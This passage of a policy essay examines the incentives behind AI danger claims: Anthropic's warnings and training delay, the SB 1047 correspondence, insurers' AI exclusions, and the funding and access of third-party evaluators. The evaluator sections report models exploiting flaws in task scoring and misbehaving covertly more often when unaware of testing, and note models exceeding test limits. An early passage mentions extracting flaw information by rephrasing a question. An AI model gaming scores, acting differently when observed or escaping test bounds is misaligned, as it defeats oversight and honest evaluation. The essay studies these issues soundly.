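Danger claims can also lose a company money. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's researchers prompted the order when they told the White House that they could get Fable 5 to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), so its flagship products were unavailable for almost three weeks while it was preparing to go public.

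Amazon had conflicting interests, since it had invested some $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models. In April, Anthropic had described its model's hacking skills as a potentially severe threat to national security. In June, it called the flaw that Amazon found minor and argued that rival models could produce the same information without any trick. The two statements are compatible, because building a working attack is harder than describing a flaw, but Anthropic stressed the danger when it was choosing its own customers and played it down when the government was choosing them. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, although many of their companies rely on such models.

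Anthropic's warnings may have contributed to the order, but how much is uncertain. The Pentagon had already fallen out with the company over military use of its models, and Amazon's test was the immediate trigger. But Anthropic had been discussing Mythos Preview's offensive abilities with US officials since at least April, which can only have made an order easier to justify. If the warnings were meant to keep regulators away, as Kayser-Bril suggests, they did not prevent the order.

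The harm Anthropic suffered after its April warning reveals little about its motive, because the company may have wanted publicity and misjudged how the government would react. Its later warnings are more informative. By September it knew that if it frightened officials, they could take its products off the market, and Amodei kept issuing warnings anyway. But investors soon bought more of its shares than it had planned to sell, so the company may have judged that the attention was worth the risk.

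### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic made its clearest attempt to back its words with a sacrifice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

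Whether the delay works as a costly signal depends on how much Anthropic gave up. A rough upper limit is easy to calculate. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the delay pushed that entire growth curve back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be lower by

$$1 - 1.47^{-6/13} \approx 16\%$$

because a quarter has 13 weeks. On third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, that is about $2.8 billion a quarter. The true figure is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can go on selling its existing models, and its smaller experiments continue on computers that would otherwise sit idle. The pause on releases may cost more than the delay in training, but it has no fixed length.

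Even a fraction of $2.8 billion is more than OpenAI gave up over GPT-2, and a lot to pay for publicity that Anthropic could get free by publishing another essay. The timing is ambiguous because Amodei announced the delay 12 days after the company set the final terms of its share sale, so the news can't have helped to sell those shares or put buyers off. On balance, the delay supports the view that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, though less strongly than a longer delay, or one announced before the sale, would have.

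Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. A small effect is plausible when one company slows one training run, because its rivals and its own research continue. The size of a company's sacrifice therefore doesn't show how much it protects anyone.

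Amodei's stated aim was to improve security and alignment, and the forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive doesn't measure progress on either. It would be a fair criticism if Anthropic had promised to hold back AI in general. Six weeks spent making a model harder to steal could be worthwhile even if the model is just as capable afterwards and rivals catch up on schedule. If Anthropic published what it fixed in that time, outsiders could judge whether the work was worthwhile.

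## California's SB 1047 and the insurers' AI exclusions

American negligence law generally holds people liable only for harms that a reasonably careful person could have foreseen, so a developer sued over harm from its model gains by calling the harm unforeseeable. Public warnings weaken that defence. A company that has said for years that its models might help someone attack a hospital would struggle to convince a jury that such an attack was unforeseeable, so its warnings carry slightly more legal risk than critics of AI "doomsaying" acknowledge.

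The judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose extra testing would cost $5 million and could prevent a disaster costing $500 million. Skipping the tests is negligent if the chance of the disaster was above 1%. Courts treat the formula as a guide and rarely do the sum, but it shows where the argument over AI lies. Lawyers can estimate *B* and *L* roughly. Nobody knows *P* for a new AI model, and a developer that persuades a court *P* looked negligible at the time had no duty to pay for the tests.

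### The letters about SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made part of this duty law. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, test their models, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so the bill would have required care over models that nobody could yet inspect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost.

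Meta told the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the science wasn't ready. In a June 2024 letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta executive Rob Sherman complained of a mandate to meet "standards that don't exist" and wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill envisioned.

Meta was telling the public something different. A month before its statement to the legislator, it had joined 15 other companies at a summit in Seoul in promising to publish frameworks for assessing severe risks from their models. A month after the statement, it released Llama 3.1 and reported that, in its own tests, the model had given no significant help to people planning chemical or biological attacks. A company can use a test in good faith even if the test is too crude to justify legal penalties for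 failing it. Even so, Meta relied on such tests to reassure its users, but told a legislator that no benchmarks existed when they might have led to penalties. Both statements concern the same kind of danger, so Meta does badly on the first of the four tests, which is whether a speaker tells different audiences different things.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that disclosed holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, made the argument at greater length. The bill's draft at the time required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might cause. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that officers would have to guess which dangers to include, and that lawyers would tell them to include everything, which would make the certificates uninformative. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors lend his prediction some support.

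Ramaswamy was much more confident when predicting the cost of the bill. He wrote that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, so it was a "virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. At that rate, compute grows a hundredfold in a little over three years. His views that compute is predictable and harm isn't are consistent, and the research on scaling would mostly support him. His evidence about cost was weaker. He argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups because many had raised more than that from investors, but a company needn't spend all the money it raises on training one model.

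He also called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", because existing laws already ban bioweapons and large cyberattacks. Those laws punish attackers but don't require developers to check whether their models would help someone carry out an attack.

Trade groups made conflicting arguments about the risk. NetChoice (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical", while SIIA and CTA (2024) argued that no standards existed to measure the risk of misuse and error in frontier models. If the risk can't be measured, there is no basis for dismissing it. NetChoice's evidence was that no one had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, but that is to be expected because the bill was aimed at future models. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected to rules against models that result in "any kind of foreseeable harm", including harms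 not caused directly by the model, although negligence law already covers foreseeable harm.

People with less to gain made some of the same objections. Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, wrote that the outcomes developers had to certify would be "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* quotes eight members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what users do. So at least some of those who claimed that nobody could certify a model as safe were sincere, and the claim was probably true, but that doesn't mean developers had no duty to look for risks. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), by three prominent AI researchers and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, supported the bill and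 called it "the bare minimum" given the severe risks they expected from the next generation of models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

OpenAI did not discuss forecasting in its letter opposing the bill, though it knew more than almost anyone about predicting what models can do. OpenAI (2024) argued that national security belongs to the federal government, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener answered that the company hadn't criticised a single provision. OpenAI had said in its GPT-4 report a year earlier that predicting capabilities matters for safety, and in May 2023 Altman had suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most powerful models. The letter is consistent with both statements,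 since OpenAI objected in it to who would regulate. Whether OpenAI meant that objection could be judged by what it did when Congress took up the subject.

Anthropic's two letters come closest in this correspondence to a statement against interest. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that most existing models couldn't cause a catastrophe, but that there was a "strong likelihood" models would be able to in the near future. It also said that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk, and called AI safety a "nascent field". Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and still found it ambiguous the first time they applied it to a product.

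Anthropic therefore proposed that the state make developers publish safety plans and punish them for lying about those plans, but not judge the contents before any harm had occurred. If a defect in a developer's plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer should share the liability, even if a terrorist had carried out the attack. Courts don't blame the maker of a terrorist's laptop, because the maker couldn't have prevented the misuse. Anthropic argued that AI developers owe a duty to investigate a model's catastrophic uses because they can train it to refuse, an argument that a future plaintiff could cite against Anthropic itself.

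The proposal would also have weakened the parts of the bill most likely to cost Anthropic money soon. It dropped the new regulator and most lawsuits brought before any harm occurred, and extended the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. In exchange, Anthropic accepted liability for an event that might never happen. Such liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion of damage bears a tenth of the cost, so its shareholders have less reason to prevent it.

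In August, after the legislature had adopted many of the company's amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It praised the bill for making developers share responsibility for "foreseeable downstream risks", and listed regulating insurance as one way to strengthen incentives. It also made a testable forecast that models might, in as little as one to three years, develop abilities in cyber and biology that could be seriously misused. Claude Mythos Preview appeared about 20 months later, and the cyber half of the forecast has held up well.

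Anthropic thus told legislators the same thing it told everyone else. It accepted a rule that could have cost it a great deal, though it pressed hard to make the rule less expensive. Its backing was lukewarm, but of the four companies, only Anthropic said the bill would probably do more good than harm.

### From SB 53 to the FRONTIER Act

The month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three academics what California should do instead. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accepted the industry's premise that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation, but rejected the conclusion that lawmakers should wait. They argued that policy should draw on prediction, modelling and adversarial testing as well as on harms that have already occurred. Where evidence is poor, the state can make companies produce more of it by requiring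 them to publish their safety practices and report incidents. This is a good answer to Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, because even if the tests are too immature for the state to set a pass mark, that doesn't justify companies keeping the results to themselves.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, took roughly this course. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but drops the broad liability of SB 1047. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it three weeks before he signed, without making its support conditional on amendments. The bill required little change from Anthropic, which already published such a framework. Amodei's position on federal law put him more at odds with Washington. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that he called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules "too blunt"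 and asked Congress to make developers disclose how they test.

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the version the governor signed that December. By then Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had chosen the law's sponsor, Alex Bores, as the first politician it would try to defeat. Brockman's donations aren't OpenAI's policy, but a donation is stronger evidence of what the donor wants than a statement of support is, because it costs more.

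By June 2026 Congress had its own draft bill, which closely followed the state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. This fits what OpenAI had told Wiener in 2024, and counts against the suspicion that it favored federal rules only because it expected none to pass. But OpenAI may also have been responding to the laws that California and New York had passed by then, which a federal law might replace.

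The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A danger that nobody could foresee falls outside this definition, so developers would still gain from calling a danger unforeseeable.

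The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test is close to Hand's formula, and someone has to estimate *P*. The bill gives much of that job to independent verifiers, which the government would license and which would have to disclose their funders. Each would propose its own benchmarks, and could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Verifiers could therefore be penalised for bad predictions, unlike anyone who wrote to Wiener. They would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

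LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July. It would require more of the labs than SB 53 does. It would also set federal rules, which OpenAI wanted. Anthropic wanted the state to stay out of the contents of safety plans until something went wrong, but had also called third-party auditors and private regulators acceptable. Backing this bill would therefore be better evidence of sincerity than endorsing SB 53 was.

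Its supporters expect it to help insurers as well. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that insurers can't cover catastrophic AI risk today because they have no trusted third party to assess it. Insurers have been acting as if this is true, but Andrew Freedman has a stake in the proposed remedy, because he runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification.

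### How insurers wrote AI out of their policies

Insurers lose money on claims if they charge too little for a risk, and lose customers to rivals if they charge too much. That should make them more careful about prediction than companies writing to a governor. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* names AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley.

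They and others gave reasons that were mostly about predictability. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Mosaic, an insurer that sells specialist cover for software with AI features, called the outputs of language models "a black box" and declined to insure them. *Insurers could pull back from AI coverage* (2025), by the Canadian law firm Fasken, adds that developers, integrators and users may share responsibility, and that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once.

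Some of the proposed wording was very broad. Berkley drafted an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quotes another Berkley exclusion, for the policies that protect directors and officers from lawsuits. It removes cover for a company's statements about AI, including any assessment of the threats AI poses to its business. If an executive wrongly tells investors that AI risk is under control and they sue, a policy with this exclusion will not cover the claim.

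Standard wording made exclusions easy to adopt. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts policy language that most American insurers can use. Its broadest AI form, which took effect in January 2026, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, says that AI creates exposures nobody considered when setting premiums, and that without the option to exclude it, underwriters might refuse a customer altogether (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

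Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state filing records for AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites The Information's finding that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests for AI exclusions from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

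A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion in one state, but it doesn't show that any customer's policy contains the clause, and one insurer can make dozens of filings. The headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) therefore overstates what the number of filings shows (CGL is commercial general liability, the standard business policy). Lam said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms, and in September a think tank found that most policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

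### Why shared failures are hard to insure

Other companies sell AI cover and say the risk can be measured. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling policies that pay out if a customer's AI, which Armilla assesses first, performs worse than expected. These companies and the insurers that exclude AI can both be right, because they are concerned with different quantities.

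Take an insurer with 10,000 customers, each of whom has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI failure. The average total loss is $100 million a year, or $10,000 per customer. The insurer must also hold enough money to survive a very bad year, say the worst in a thousand, and its investors want an 8% return on that reserve. Ignoring office costs, the premium is

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\bar{L} + 0.08\,(L_{\text{bad}} - \bar{L})}{10{,}000}$$

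where *L̄* is the average yearly loss and *L*<sub>bad</sub> the loss in the very bad year.

| How the AI failures occur | Average yearly loss | Loss in the very bad year | Premium per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | $100 million | $132 million | $10,300 |
| Customers split evenly over ten unrelated models | $100 million | $2 billion | $25,200 |
| All customers use one model, which fails for everyone or no one | $100 million | $10 billion | $89,200 |

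Each customer's chance of a loss is 1% in every row, so better data on how often models fail would not close the gap. A business won't pay $89,200 to insure against an average loss of $10,000, and few insurers could set aside $10 billion for one product, so at that point cover is no longer sold.

Suspecting that failures are correlated can raise the premium nearly as much as knowing that they are. Suppose the insurer thinks failures are probably independent, but gives the last row a one-in-five chance of being right. The probability of a $10 billion year is then 0.2%, or once in 500 years. Because that is more frequent than once in a thousand years, the insurer must still hold the full reserve and charge $89,200. It would have to be at least 90% sure that failures were independent to charge much less.

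A company like Armilla can test a customer's system and estimate the 1%. It can also cap each policy so that it can afford even a shared failure, which leaves the customer with any loss above the cap. Neither step measures how likely a widely used model is to fail for everybody in the same week. Anthropic's prospectus lists limited insurance capacity among the company's risks.

### Whether exclusions are better evidence than letters

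An exclusion costs the insurer money only if customers object to it, and many haven't noticed. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that most brokers' clients haven't checked their cover. Such buyers learn what a policy covered only after making a claim. If an insurer can drop AI from a policy without cutting the premium or losing the customer, it gains by doing so, however predictable AI is.

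In many cases, the insurers were also withdrawing coverage they had never meant to sell. Older policies covered AI losses by default because nobody had thought to exclude them. Excluding them now corrects that oversight, whatever the insurer thinks about how predictable AI is. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that some insurers may choose to cover AI risks instead, probably for an additional premium. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it "has no plans to implement" its exclusions and wanted the option to use them. Because filing for that option costs almost nothing, it is weak evidence of what AIG believes.

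Mosaic's refusal to insure language models is more persuasive because it meant giving up income. The company already sells AI cover and could have charged for this too. The backers of Armilla's policies risked their own money on the opposite judgment, though for narrower failures. Both decisions deserve more weight than a letter to Wiener, because each company is worse off financially if it has misjudged the risk.

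People who comment on the exclusions have interests too. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by finding cover for clients. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD, argues that insurers should instead demand safeguards from their customers, as they did for cyberattacks. But the same safeguards may not work for AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), which features the founder Erin Kenneally, reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, sells underwriters the evidence they would need to do better.

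On balance, the insurers' behaviour modestly supports the claim that AI losses are hard to price, particularly losses that would hit many customers at once. It isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because an insurer will avoid a risk it can't estimate even if the true figure is low. It also helps the companies that opposed SB 1047 less than they might like, because if developers can't predict the harm and insurers won't cover it, the loss falls on customers and victims, who are least able to reduce it.

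## Companies and nonprofits that test AI models for danger

Insurers that can't price AI risk want someone else to measure it, as do governments and many of the labs' customers, but few organisations offer to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small group of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, working alongside a few government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

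An evaluator's income depends on clients believing both that danger is hard to predict without tests and that tests make it predictable. These beliefs are in tension, but a client who lacked either one would have no reason to pay for tests.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a company would earn $100 million by releasing a model, but would also have to pay for $1 billion of damage if the model were dangerous. Without a test, the company should release the model only if the chance of danger is below 10%. A test is worth whatever it adds to the company's expected profit.

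| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that misses half of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.9 million | $0.45 million |
| 10% | $90 million | $45 million |
| 90% | $10 million | Nothing |

In the middle row, a company without a test breaks even whether it releases the model or not. With a perfect test it earns $100 million nine times out of ten. In the last row, the weaker test is worthless because the company should hold the model back whatever the result.

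Evaluators therefore have more to gain from exaggerating how little anyone can know before a test, and how much they can know afterwards, than from exaggerating danger, which is the common suspicion. An evaluator that convinced everyone a model was almost certainly dangerous would lose most of its business.

Even honest evaluators have a lot of discretion over results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, raising a model's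 token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

OpenAI has interests here too. It asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. The request is reasonable because a real attacker would use good tools, but it also makes OpenAI's models look stronger and Codex look like the standard coding agent.

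Tests also wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a model's score as

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* a systematic bias, such as the boost from questions that leaked into its training data, *ε* random error and *B* the validity of the test. If validity halves, the random part of the score doubles. Validity falls as models improve, because a question separates good models from better ones only if it is about as hard as the best of them can manage. Writing such questions takes rare experts, and gets more expensive each time.

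An evaluator can therefore truthfully tell clients that last year's tests are no longer good enough. Esposito and Zhang also argue that private producers will spend too little on validity, because they collect only part of the value that a good test creates. Suppose a test that costs *I* million dollars to produce is worth 20√*I* million dollars to society. Spending $100 million would be best for society, but a producer who collects a quarter of the value profits most by spending $6.25 million. Their evidence that experts are scarce comes from micro1, a platform that supplies experts and gains if buyers think they are scarce, but the argument about underinvestment doesn't rely on that data.

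### Apollo Research's call for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) makes both of the claims that benefit an evaluator. Apollo wrote it with AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage started after leaving OpenAI. In black-box testing, the evaluator sees only what a model writes. Some models notice that they are being tested, and one that is also capable of deception could behave well until its release. Apollo therefore concludes that evaluators need white-box access, which lets them examine and alter what happens inside the model.

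There is good evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo also cites Anthropic's research on the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken signs of test awareness 6.5% of the time, although the model mentioned being tested only 0.8% of the time. Anthropic would have to grant the access that Apollo wants, and it conceded in its draft prospectus that a model's awareness of tests limits the company's ability to assess safety.

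Apollo goes too far when it says evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Suppose a model misbehaves openly in 20% of tests and hides misbehaviour in at most another 6.5%. The true rate is then at most 26.5%, so the test is still a decent guide. If the model misbehaves openly in only 0.1% of tests, the true rate could be 6.6%, which is 66 times the measured rate. Test awareness is therefore a serious problem for measuring rare deception, which is Apollo's speciality, and a smaller one for much other testing.

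Less evidence suggests that white-box access would solve the problem. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in two models and saw some increase in misbehaviour. This shows that the signals affect behaviour, but not that the models behave as they would after release once the signals are suppressed.

Apollo asks for outside evaluators to receive a model's raw reasoning, its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards and the ability to retrain it. It also wants them to have the same access as a company's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it, and suggests that European guidelines and American procurement rules could require all this. Apollo is one of the few organisations that could do this work. It discloses in the post that it specialises in AI deception, works with all the frontier labs and ran the o3 project with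 OpenAI, but doesn't mention that the proposal would bring it more work or say who pays for its current work. Readers can discount the recommendation a little because of Apollo's commercial interest, but the o3 experiment is as informative as it would be if Apollo had nothing to gain.

### A map of 519 evaluations

Apollo's position is typical of a small field where the same names keep appearing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

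The cards cite 519 evaluations, or about seven each. Developers ran 68% of them internally, which leaves just over two outside evaluations per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Most of their funding comes from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders had chosen evaluators at random.

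Funding for AI evaluators would be more concentrated than chance predicts in any case, because donors who care about AI danger naturally support the few groups that study it. The effects of that concentration on the field matter more. Evaluators with the same funder may share its blind spots, and they would all shrink if it lost interest.

The mapping relies on public documents, so it can include only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), for example, describes a policy that sorts information, including information about funding and relationships with labs, into six levels, from public to tightly restricted. Funding has gone undisclosed in practice, as it did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The count of evaluators who take developers' money is therefore a minimum.

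The 68% could be off in either direction. Evaluators publish some of their work outside system cards, which would make the internal share look too high, but developers may also run many tests they never mention, which would make it look too low. A count also gives a quick automated test the same weight as a three-week investigation, and it can't show whether any funder influenced a result.

### Who pays, and who can say no

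Labs can influence evaluators through more than money, because they decide who may examine an unreleased model and, in many cases, what the evaluator may publish.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, with a small EU contract; labs supply free use of models | Labs | METR, though labs can withhold confidential material |
| Apollo Research | Not stated in its call for access | Labs | Labs report many of its results in system cards |
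| Irregular | Investors and clients | Labs | Labs report some of its results in system cards |
| AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Labs, by agreement | The institute publishes its own reports |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard yet |

METR is a nonprofit that has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses "significant free tokens" from them. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier lab employees. This independence leaves it short of money. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report*, it was looking for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it also has to compete with the labs for staff. The free tokens are a form of support too, because METR would struggle to do its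 work if the labs withdrew them.

METR can publish much more freely than it used to. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. For its Frontier Risk Report in 2026, METR let Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, but gave them no editorial control.

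In October Anthropic went further and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting employee-level access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which gives Anthropic a reason not to use redactions to hide embarrassing results.

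Other labs have promised less. OpenAI's safety framework commits it to outside evaluation of a model's dangerous abilities only if it decides that deeper testing is warranted, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 25% for its commitment to have third parties replicate its evaluations. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a collaboration that let an evaluator test a Google model without Google seeing the questions, which stops a developer from training for the test. The partners published their method but not the model's scores.

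Irregular, a for-profit security company, raised $80 million in 2025. Its investors want it to grow, and frontier labs are its most obvious customers, so it would lose more money than METR would by quarrelling with one. Government institutes don't need the labs' fees, but they rely on the labs for early access, and a government that hopes AI companies will invest in its country has its own reasons to be tactful. Public and private funding also overlap. The AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders, and the charity Founders Pledge has paid two nonprofits, FAR.AI and Apart Research, to develop or run tests that the EU's AI Office needs for enforcement.

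### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

A month before it announced METR's access, Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a shared pool or from governments. Anthropic explained that neither source exists yet.

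A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, or 40 times what METR wanted for one line of work. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it could afford to lose the evaluation contract. It has more to lose from its business with Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that Accenture would set up a business group around Claude, train about 30,000 of its staff to use it and offer Claude Code to tens of thousands of its developers. Accenture has since become the largest user of Claude Code. A damning report on Claude's safety would hurt a product that Accenture recommends to its clients.

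Anthropic's criteria for independence, published in October, exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may not depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it builds a business on Claude, so it doesn't clearly meet those criteria. To its credit, Anthropic was open about the funding problem and admitted, without needing to, that its arrangement was second best. But the admission doesn't reduce the conflict of interest, and Anthropic could have begun with an evaluator that doesn't sell its products.

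Hiring an outside tester also makes it less clear who is responsible when a test goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both had models go beyond the limits of a test in 2026. When a vendor supplies the test environment, the lab can blame the vendor's security, the vendor can blame the lab's model or instructions, and both may be partly right. Anthropic wrote in the Accenture announcement that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". If it keeps to that, it will be less able to blame an outside evaluator.

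### Donors with shares in a lab

Some philanthropists who fund the testing of AI models have also invested in AI labs. Anthropic's announcement of its 2021 funding round named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as lead investor and Eric Schmidt as another investor. METR lists support from Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife, and through recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a $548,000 grant from Tallinn through that fund in 2025. METR's stated ban covers donations from employees of frontier labs but doesn't mention investors.

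Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, is larger. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the foundation has supplied 30% to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding, though METR doesn't name it as a donor.

These ties are conflicts of interest, but they are weak evidence of bias. A donor who still held Anthropic shares might prefer a lenient report on the company. However, Tallinn was funding research on AI danger years before Anthropic existed, and a donor who wanted to protect an investment could choose not to fund the company's critics. The greater risk is probably that donors and evaluators share assumptions about which dangers deserve attention.

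### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

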